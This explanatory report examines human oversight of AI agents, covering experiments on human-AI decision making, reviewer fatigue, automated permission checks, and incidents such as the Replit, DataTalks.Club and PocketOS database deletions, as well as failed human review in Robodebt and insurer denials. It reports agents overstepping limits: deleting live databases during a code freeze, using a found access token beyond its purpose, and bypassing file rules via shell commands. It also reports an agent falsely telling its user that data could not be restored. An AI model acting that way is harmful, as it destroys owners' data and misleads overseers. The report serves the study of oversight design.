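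On average, a person and an AI together did better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians usually consider small. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

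Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same researchers:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. People who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject, so their corrections introduce more errors than they fix.

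Human-AI combinations showed a performance loss when people chose between fixed options, as at an approval gate. They did better when people created something, such as a text or an image, although that gain was small enough to be due to chance. Explanations of the AI's reasoning made no significant difference on average.

Most of these experiments predate today's agents, and in more than 95 percent of the systems, the AI advised a person who made the final decision. AI has since improved a great deal, so there are probably more tasks now that it does better alone. If the pattern still holds, a company should be wary of letting a reviewer overrule an agent on tasks the agent does better, unless the reviewer has information that the agent lacks.

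A newer analysis gives more reason for hope. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that only ten had experiments in which people learned whether their decisions were right. A typical experiment had 30 cases in a single session, with no practice or feedback, so participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

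When people received explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people received both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.30, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain. None of the papers compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so other differences between the papers could explain the result. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people in their own experiment did not learn to disregard poor advice, even with explanations and several rounds of practice.

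In the coding study, programmers fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. This is some evidence that feedback helps, though practice alone may have produced some of the gain. Feedback is scarce in ordinary work because few errors surface, and those that do may take months. The property company could give the bookkeeper faster feedback by telling her each week which planted invoices she had missed.

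Two judges can also be useful when they work independently. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses. Combining the answers of people and AI systems gave better diagnoses than either produced alone, because they made different kinds of errors. At an approval gate, by contrast, the reviewer responds to a proposal the agent has already made. The lettings officer's procedure is closer to the study's, because she notes her own view of an application before seeing the agent's.

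### When overseeing wears down the overseer

Fatigue passes after a rest, but reviewers can also gradually lose the skill that review requires. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. After a year of approving the agent's payments, the bookkeeper may no longer remember what a plumber normally charges, and would then struggle to recognise a padded invoice even when alert.

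Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train later versions on it. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent could learn to write confident summaries that nobody examines, which would make the next reviewer's job harder.

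The paper argues a position and reports no new experiment. It draws on decades of research on automation, which supports the general worry about skill loss, and on recent studies of people who use AI to write or to program. Some of the evidence comes from users' own accounts. For example, one person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues felt that their coding skills were getting rusty. Such evidence makes skill loss likely but doesn't show how fast someone who reviews an agent's work would lose the ability to catch its errors. Measuring that would require following reviewers for months, and the experiments described here lasted a single session.

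Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies. The experiments support some of them better than others:

| Remedy | Example in the property company | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The lettings officer records her view before she sees the agent's. | Earlier experiments with AI advice support it, but users may dislike it. |
| Choosing what to review, and how | The bookkeeper sees only payments to new or changed accounts. | Mixed. In Yan's study, people blocked almost as much overreach with ten prompts as with 18. |
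| Monitoring the reviewer | The manager plants faulty invoices. | It measures the catch rate directly. Whether it also raises the rate is less certain. |
| Training and practice | The bookkeeper processes some invoices without the agent. | Skilled programmers caught more defects, but nobody tested whether training helped. |
| Workload and breaks | Two people share the reviews. | Anthropic's testers did worse late in a session, but the study did not test breaks. |
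| Design of the role | The reviewer gains nothing from a quick approval. | None of these experiments tested it. |

Having people set rules in advance is a sensible remedy, but it may fail. Yan let a third group write standing rules before the simulated day began. For spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data, they could tell the agent to go ahead, to ask or never to do it. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the overreach that came back to them. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

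Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff rather than to improve the review. If the bookkeeper fears for her job, she may start holding every unusual invoice so that she never misses a planted one. This is why her purpose statement also counts the correct payments she makes late.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for someone to read, while an agent asks people to authorise actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They also respond to the objection that better displays will solve the problem. They agree that displays help but doubt that they can make up for exhaustion or lost skill. The results on displays fit this answer.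 More information helped considerably in one study, while in another a clearer display mainly made people faster and more confident.

The last objection is that agents will become so well aligned with people's wishes that oversight becomes unnecessary. One reply is that nobody has demonstrated such agents and that safety rules require oversight now. A reviewer is also likely to catch a smaller share of an agent's errors as the agent improves and they become rarer. But fewer errors also mean less harm to prevent, and at some point the cost rule will favour removing the reviewer from routine approvals even if she would otherwise remain alert.

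Mitchell and colleagues and Anthropic both observe that people stop reading approval requests. Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to invest in better conditions for reviewers, while Anthropic has handed most approvals to software. Experiments could help settle this disagreement by comparing an automated check with well-rested, trained reviewers who see good evidence and few requests. Anthropic's study compared its check with people who had few of these advantages.

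### Effects that planted errors do not measure

Approving actions is only part of overseeing an agent. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers describe anticipating an agent's failures, configuring it to prevent them and revising its plan before it starts. An experiment that plants an error at the approval step does not measure how many errors this preparation prevents.

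A reviewer can be useful for reasons other than catching errors, such as deterring dishonest contractors. Planted invoices can't measure deterrence, because no dishonest contractor sends them. To measure it, the company could tell a random half of its contractors that a bookkeeper reads every invoice, then compare how many padded invoices arrive from each half.

Dignity is harder to test, though researchers could survey refused applicants about whether they felt listened to. Accountability also depends on a judgment about what is fair. Anthropic's vendor could record which tester approved a dangerous command, but not whether it would be fair to blame that person if the command did damage at a real company.

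## Records of agents at work, and of errors that could not be undone

Tests with planted errors measure how well reviewers catch them, but not how often people step into an agent's ordinary work or what happens when nobody does. Companies that sell agents have published some figures on this, and people whose data an agent destroyed have described what went wrong.

### How often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents that customers had built on the company's models. Claude classified each call after reading it with the agent's instructions and the conversation so far. By its labels, 80 percent of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions; 73 percent involved a person in some way; and 0.8 percent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

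The 73 percent is probably too high. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said a call involved nobody, but it sometimes found a person where there was none. Being involved can also mean much less than approving the action. But a customer's staff may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

People took part in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give the agent more freedom.

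The 0.8 percent figure matters most for deciding where to put a person. If it held for the property company, whose agent makes 10,000 tool calls a week, 80 calls a week would be irreversible. A member of staff could review each for five minutes and finish in under seven hours. The company's share would be higher, because its agent pays contractors and writes to tenants all day. Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files hundreds of times in one job. Some calls in the sample were probably tests with no real consequences.

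Claude also could see only the conversation, not the customer's systems. A command to run a program's tests looks harmless even if those tests erase a live database, so the 0.8 percent may leave out the irreversible actions that nobody expected.

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

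Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The figures fit this, but other explanations are possible. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some newcomers may not yet have found the setting that turns this off. People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start.

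Nor does an interruption necessarily mean that someone caught an error. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by their apparent reasons, and these were the most common:

| Why the agent stopped | Why the user interrupted |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches (35%) | To supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results (21%) | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%) |
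| To clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) | The user had enough help to continue alone (7%) |
| To ask for missing credentials or access (12%) | The user wanted to take the next step personally (7%) |
| To get approval for an action (11%) | The user's requirements had changed (5%) |

On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Involving a person this way takes little of her time, because she is needed only when the agent has a question. However, Anthropic did not measure whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

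### The change from manual approval to an automated check

Anthropic reported that by August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97 percent of permission prompts but rejecting 39 percent of the plans the agent showed them before starting. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the contrast with plans is more useful than the 97 percent alone. It shows that people will object when they are asked only once and about something they have an opinion on. But users may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

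Many users had already removed the prompts themselves. In June, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check.

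These percentages describe flagged sessions only, and the safety systems may flag the two kinds at different rates. If they flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manually approved sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 sessions with the automated check, the flagged sessions would include 63 seriously harmful ones in the first group and 72 in the second. Serious harm would then be more common with the automated check. The rates could differ in this way if attempts blocked by the check also trigger flags, which would add many harmless sessions to the second group. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates.

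Users also chose their own mode. Those working on live systems may be more likely to keep manual approval, and their mistakes would do more damage in either mode. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence for the check, because the check was tested on the same commands as the people were.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that Claude Code originally asked before every file change and every shell command, a typed instruction that operates the computer directly. The automated check became available as a preview in March and to everyone in July, then became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow a week later on the same plans, and that administrators at large companies would receive an email before the default changed for them.

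Cursor, a competing coding product, has made a similar check the default for new users. The company reports in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) that the check blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews. The agent then often finds a safer route, so only about 7 percent of chats are interrupted.

When Claude Code blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product returns to manual approval. The person therefore sees fewer requests, and these come from sessions in which the software has already found a problem.

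Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The 17 percent miss rate it reported for ordinary use is based on only 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic's engineers examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning that it could overwrite the shared history. In such cases the user has information that the software lacks, because she knows what she meant.

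### Four cases of destroyed data

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, which also hosted the app's data. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. The agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which, according to Fortune (2025), held records on about 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

Lemkin had not approved the deletion. According to SFist (2025), he had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing." But this was only an instruction to the model, and the software around it did not hold the command for his approval. An approval gate would probably have helped if it had shown him that the command would erase the live database.

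Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt a reported incident offline with invented data. They asked agents to repair a search function in a project whose tests used the live site's database, so running the tests erased the site's records. Agents based on five recent models erased the records in about half of the runs, but never in 15 runs where the tests had their own temporary database. A person asked to approve "run the tests" would have had little reason to refuse. The real command may have looked more alarming, because the rebuilt version fills in details that the reports leave out.

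The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered him a refund and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which protects live data whether or not anyone reads a prompt.

In the second case, a person skipped a check that was already available. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev describes how Claude Code wiped out DataTalks.Club, his online course platform, in early 2026. He was moving another website to Amazon's cloud using Terraform, a program that sets up and deletes cloud systems. Terraform can produce a plan of what it will create, change or delete before carrying it out. Grigorev let the agent run both steps without reading the plan himself.

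Fortune (2026) reported that a setup mistake on Grigorev's new laptop caused the software to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. It erased the network, the services and a database with years of course data. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent had earlier advised against running the two sites on shared infrastructure, and the deletion also removed the recovery snapshots. Someone who read Terraform's list before the deletion would probably have noticed the course database on it. Amazon's support staff helped Grigorev restore the data. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he takes responsibility and argues that limiting an agent's access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

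PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database in April 2026. Its founder, Crane, describes the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. An agent in Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups within nine seconds by sending a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account of the deletion, which nobody had requested. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's computer. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours, whereas the older route the agent used carried them out immediately.

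An approval gate in Cursor would have shown a web request containing the command "volumeDelete" and a long identification code. An experienced engineer might have stopped on seeing the command, but could not have told from the code that the volume held the live database. Railway was better placed to ask for confirmation, because it could have named the database. It would also have had to ask a person, since an agent holding the token could confirm the deletion itself.

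Crane initially believed that his latest usable backup was three months old. Railway then recovered the data from disaster backups it keeps elsewhere, and extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, so PocketOS and its customers lost more than a day of work even though the database was fully recovered.

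The fourth case is the hardest for an approval gate. In September 2026, a developer reported that he had told Claude Code to copy some files, correct the copies and leave the originals alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) recounts that the first ten tasks went well. In the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild a test folder that contained 614 links to the developer's working files. While clearing the folder, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 working files in less than two minutes, along with about 7,300 files it was supposed to delete. The saved versions that could have restored the working files were also gone.

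The only source for this account is one person's post, which is no longer online. If it is accurate, a confirmation prompt before the deletion would probably not have helped. The developer had asked for a new test folder, so a request to clear the old one would have looked right. He needed to see which files the command would delete.

Three of these four owners got their data back, partly through luck and other companies' help, but others do not. In July 2026, Antipov reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that an agent using Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of it.

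### What larger collections of incidents show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files or could be made to. Among the reports that made clear whether the harm could be repaired, it was at least partly unrecoverable in 40 percent, took substantial effort to repair in 29 percent, and was easy to fix in 31 percent. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's 0.8 percent, which is a share of all actions. The paper covers only reported problems, and people are more likely to report a lost drive than a file they restored in a minute. The same selection affects *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), which rates 326 of 547 coding-assistant incidents as high or critical severity.

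The approval process contributed to the incidents in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, someone received a prompt that did not make clear what the command would do, and a few reports involved both. One prompt asked only whether the agent could run a setup script, without showing the code inside it.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that prompts the user about files instead of commands. It asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file, holds back all changes, and lists the affected files at the end. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the file system held the changes until the user decided. A list like this would have given the developer in the fourth case a chance to notice 48,218 unexpected deletions.

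News reports of incidents can be wrong. Wang and colleagues used AI agents to check 253 reports against the most detailed source available. They corrected 76, usually changing a number, date or model name, and found two that conflicted with their sources. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television series, but the broadcaster investigated and found human error.

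From the reports that passed this check, they selected 199 in which an agent's own action caused the harm or gave an attacker what he wanted. In 72 of them the harm was real and not just a demonstration, and 62 of the 72 involved no attacker. The most common result was data loss, in 32 cases. The most common cause was acting on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test one. Software that only looks for attackers would miss most of these errors.

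Wang and colleagues then rebuilt 96 incidents to test whether the reported cause could produce the harm. The five models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 percent of runs, compared with at most 1 percent when the researchers removed the cause. With a confirmation step, the models caused no harm. But a simulated user answered the confirmation requests and approved only actions that the task called for. Human reviewers can tire or misread a command, so the result shows what a confirmation step can achieve with an ideal reviewer.

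Another of their experiments suggests that such a reviewer would need to know the specific danger and its consequence. When the researchers added a warning that named both after each tool result, for example that the tests delete the live database, harm fell for all five models, down to 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that did not mention the danger left harm at 83 to 98 percent. The researchers gave the warnings to agents, but a person at an approval gate could presumably use the same information.

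*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 public records. Among those in which an agent based on generative AI acted, 8 percent of the cases with an approval step involved real harm, compared with 54 percent of those with full autonomy. This difference seems at first to be direct evidence that approval works.

The difference mainly reflects how the cases became public. Of the 25 cases with an approval step, 23 were weaknesses that researchers disclosed or demonstrated, usually without hurting anyone. The other two came from ordinary use, and both involved real harm. Of the 59 fully autonomous cases, 33 came from ordinary use. Nobody knows how many agents of each kind were running without incident, and companies rarely publish reports of controls that worked. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the registry to judge whether controls work. They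 also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

### Which actions developers leave to a person

Developers of coding agents disagree about even the simplest case, a change to a file. Zhong and colleagues compared the default rules of several products in a paper from spring 2026, before Anthropic changed its default:

| Product | Changing a file in the project | Using files outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
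|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Asks | Asks | Optional |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Allows | Asks before reading, blocks changes | On by default |
| Copilot in VS Code (Microsoft) | Asks | Blocks | Optional |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Asks | Blocks | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On by default |

OpenAI relied more on a closed environment, or sandbox, and less on prompts, while Microsoft asked about each change but left the sandbox optional. The rules in the first two columns cover only the products' own file tools, so they make the products look safer than they were. In 77 of the 290 reports, shell commands provided a way around such rules. An agent that could not delete a file with the approved tool could type a delete command instead. If a command failed inside the sandbox, Codex and Cursor asked the user whether to run it outside, so their protection still depended partly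 on the user answering carefully.

Anthropic now decides which actions to check according to their likely consequences. When the automated check is on, Claude Code can still change files inside the project without review, because programmers can normally compare and restore earlier versions. The check covers shell commands, web requests and files outside the project. By default it blocks more than 20 kinds of action unless the user has clearly authorised them, including mass deletion of stored data, switching off security logs and installing new software on a live system.

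Under a stricter rule, the check should never approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination. To send them, the user has to leave the automated mode or run the command herself. This requires more of her than an approval does, because she has to carry out the action and can't just click past it. The company describes a case from its own offices in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public website. The check stopped it and asked the user what to do.

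Users of Anthropic's apps and developers who use OpenAI's tools can decide which of an agent's actions need human approval. Anthropic suggests, for example, that a user might always let the agent read her calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation. This leaves the decision to the people who know what harm a mistake would do, but they may also misjudge it, as Grigorev did.

Anthropic argues that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively, rather than require a person to approve every action. It has a commercial interest in this, since it reports that business users of the automated check complete about 25 percent more code changes. The usage figures support its claim that people stop treating each prompt as a decision. But the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which is very little time for someone watching the screen to understand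 the request and stop it.

The property company therefore can't rely on a watcher for deletions and payments. It can block the agent's access to the live tenant database during maintenance, and give the agent a bank login that can prepare payments but not release them. The bookkeeper would release payments to new or changed accounts from her own login, which the agent can't use. The bank's screen would show her where the money is going.

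## Cases where people's rights depended on a reviewer

A wrong decision about a person can do more harm than the property company's wrong payments, because it can leave her without an income, medical care or a job. Inquiries and lawsuits have examined several automated systems that made or shaped such decisions, along with the people who were supposed to check them. Most of these systems came before today's agents. They averaged incomes, matched codes or calculated scores, and none could choose its own next step. The cases are still relevant because an agency or company could set up the reviewer's job just as badly around an agent.

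### Debts that nobody checked

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. Benefit recipients had to report their income every fortnight. The scheme divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with those reports. If the two differed, it automatically raised a debt, as Information Age describes.

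Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income in the second half. Averaging her earnings over the year gives her A$1,000 each fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. An expert who reported to the official inquiry explained in The Conversation that the method assumed steady earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and many others who don't work standard full-time hours.

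Before the scheme, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, according to the inquiry's findings as quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). They could ask an employer for payslips before deciding that someone owed money. The online version, which started in 2016, replaced most of this work with a letter and a website. The recipient now had to prove that the average was wrong, sometimes with payslips from as far back as 2010, and the average stood if she did not reply.

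Keeping the officers would not have been enough, though. In the scheme's first version, staff handled the cases by hand but already used averaging. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* concluded that the method was neither accurate nor lawful as the government used it. Officers who applied it therefore produced unlawful debts, and automation then produced them faster and in greater numbers. AAP reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, while Information Age reports that 526,000 received debt notices.

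Members of an appeals tribunal recognised the error long before the scheme ended. They rejected income averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department did not challenge them at the next level, where the rulings would have been public, so the decisions helped few people other than those who had appealed. The scheme ended only when a test case reached the Federal Court in 2019. The government later agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement, and in March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) was still reporting on the conduct of six people whom the inquiry had referred to it.

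The welfare agency marks the files of vulnerable people, and the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that it remove any feature that lets these marks expire automatically. Staff would have the narrow and useful task of contacting the person first and removing the mark only if she or her evidence confirmed that she was no longer vulnerable.

### Officials who were there all along

From 2013, the Dutch tax office, which pays childcare benefits, used a model to give applications a risk score. An official manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores and could demand documents from parents, stop their payments and claim money back. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor and that the official did not learn why it had picked an application. The official therefore had little basis for questioning the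 score.

Officials also did much of the harm without the model. They sometimes stopped the benefits of all the parents who used a childminding agency they suspected of fraud. The tax office interpreted the law so strictly that a parent who had failed to pay a small part of her own contribution could lose the whole benefit, so a mother who was €200 short might have to repay €10,000.

The error could have been caught at several points. In 2017 a lawyer inside the tax office advised it to compensate one group of parents, but her superiors did not act. The national ombudsman criticised the office in the same year. Parents appealed, but the highest administrative court upheld the strict interpretation until October 2019. Journalists and two members of parliament finally exposed the problem. The parliamentary committee report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) blamed lawmakers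 and judges as well as the tax office, and the government resigned in January 2021. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

This case is stronger evidence than Robodebt that human checks can fail to prevent damage, because people reviewed the applications, the legal position and the appeals. The lawyer had the right answer but no power to impose it, and the judges, who did have that power, agreed with the tax office for years.

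### Doctors who sign denials

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to check whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which Cigna considered the test or treatment acceptable. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign off on denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said.

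According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the same reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, which is the full-time work of nearly 80 doctors for those two months. The former executive who helped create the system said that reviewing each denial manually would mean hiring many more doctors.

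Cigna disputes this account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit by patients. The company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that its doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and that the system was meant to speed up approvals. Cigna also told ProPublica that the reviews take place after treatment, so they affect who pays, not whether the patient receives care.

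This defence has some merit, because a doctor may need only a moment to confirm that a code isn't on a medically sound list. But she can't tell from the code whether the patient is an exception. Cigna refused to pay for one man's $350 vitamin D test, although the test had found a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no documented history of deficiency, though he could hardly have had one without a test. An outside doctor read his medical record and overturned the decision seven months after the test.

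The court has dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits, but allowed claims that Cigna breached its duty to its members and broke California's unfair competition law. It has not yet decided whether the doctors' review was good enough. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed giving the patients until 29 October 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The trial is set for 30 November 2027.

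### A prediction on the reviewer's desk

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the company used the prediction in place of a doctor's judgment. One of the patients was Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), the company paid for about 19 days of his care, and his family then paid for nearly a year until he died.

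UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a process in which about 2,000 care coordinators, who work mostly on continuing stays, can approve care but not deny it. The company says any possible denial goes to one of about 122 doctors, who have eight to twelve weeks of training and decide without relying on nH Predict. But it also says coordinators use the tool to help set the dates on which they review a patient's stay, so the prediction can affect how soon someone questions whether the patient should remain.

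Potter, citing the news site STAT's reporting on internal documents, writes that in 2023 the company aimed to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If that is right, a coordinator could approve a longer stay but had a strong incentive not to. A purpose statement that listed only her power to extend a stay would leave out this incentive, which is more important than the power itself.

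*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, while the company was automating parts of the process. In a test of one automated model, reviews became faster and denials more frequent. According to its minutes, the company attributed the extra denials to evidence that earlier reviewers had missed. This could be true, or the software could have made reviewers more likely to refuse. The denial rate alone can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't measure how many of the patients needed the care.

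The court may not settle it either. The surviving claims are contract claims about whether the company kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions, and on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators, but let it withhold the source code (*Order*, 2026). In May, Magistrate Judge Elkins gave the patients until 31 December to ask for a class action and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

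### Recruiters who see only the shortlist

*Recruitment rewired*, a March 2026 report by the ICO, the UK regulator, draws on conversations with more than 30 employers about how they use automation in hiring. The ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without all the safeguards the law requires. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, many of these employers believed they had a person in the loop. The employers volunteered to take part and the ICO did not audit them, so the report cannot show how common the problem is across the country or how many applicants were wrongly rejected.

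Browne Jacobson, another law firm, says the mistake likely arises because employers assume they are covered if a recruiter looks at the shortlist at some point. If 500 people apply and the software shortlists 20, the recruiter may study those 20 carefully, but nobody has considered the 480 whom the software turned down. In the property company, the equivalent would be a lettings officer who meets every applicant the agent recommends but none that it refuses. The ICO adds that an employer who involves a person at one stage of hiring must do so for all the candidates at that stage.

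Generative AI adds another difficulty because it can write the material the reviewer reads. In 2025, the UK Home Office published an evaluation of a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. The tool saved about 23 minutes per case, but 9 percent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed those summaries from the trial. To find such errors, an official has to check the transcript, which uses up some of the time saved.

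Good evidence on agents that make decisions about people will probably come late. The Robodebt inquiry reported nearly four years after the scheme ended. The two American insurance cases began in 2023 and will not reach trial before the end of 2027.

### Whether a person reduces wrongful decisions

People give two reasons for wanting a human in these decisions. One is that a human reviewer prevents mistakes, a claim that evidence can confirm or refute. The other is that the people affected by a decision are owed a human reviewer, even if the reviewer doesn't change the number of mistakes.

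Robodebt gives the first claim some support, since an officer who obtained a student's payslips would have seen that she owed nothing. The Michigan benefit fraud system also supports it, since its accusations were wrong far less often where a human had reviewed the case. But the Dutch officials had their own suspicions and a harsh rule to apply, and Cigna's doctors, if the internal figures are right, had no time to find an error. The outcome in each case depended more on what the reviewer could see and was allowed to do than on whether there was a reviewer.

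A more serious objection is that people may decide worse than the software would. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another in the same court to 88 percent. Differences between the cases can hardly explain all of that gap. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied New York judges' decisions about which defendants to release before trial, and estimated that an algorithm could have reduced crime among released defendants by up to 25 percent without jailing more people. The estimate came from a simulation that assumed the algorithm's prediction would replace the judge's decision, not just inform it.

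Human decisions also take time, and the delay can hurt the person the review is meant to protect. If every application had to wait two weeks for human approval, including those the agent would have accepted, some applicants would have nowhere to live in the meantime. Requiring review only for refusals, as California does for health insurers, avoids most of this harm.

The claim is therefore true of only some reviewers, and an institution can test whether it is true of its own. The lettings officer's purpose statement already requires a colleague to decide a random sample of files from scratch. If the officer's decisions agree with the colleague's no more often than the agent's do, accuracy is not a reason to keep the officer.

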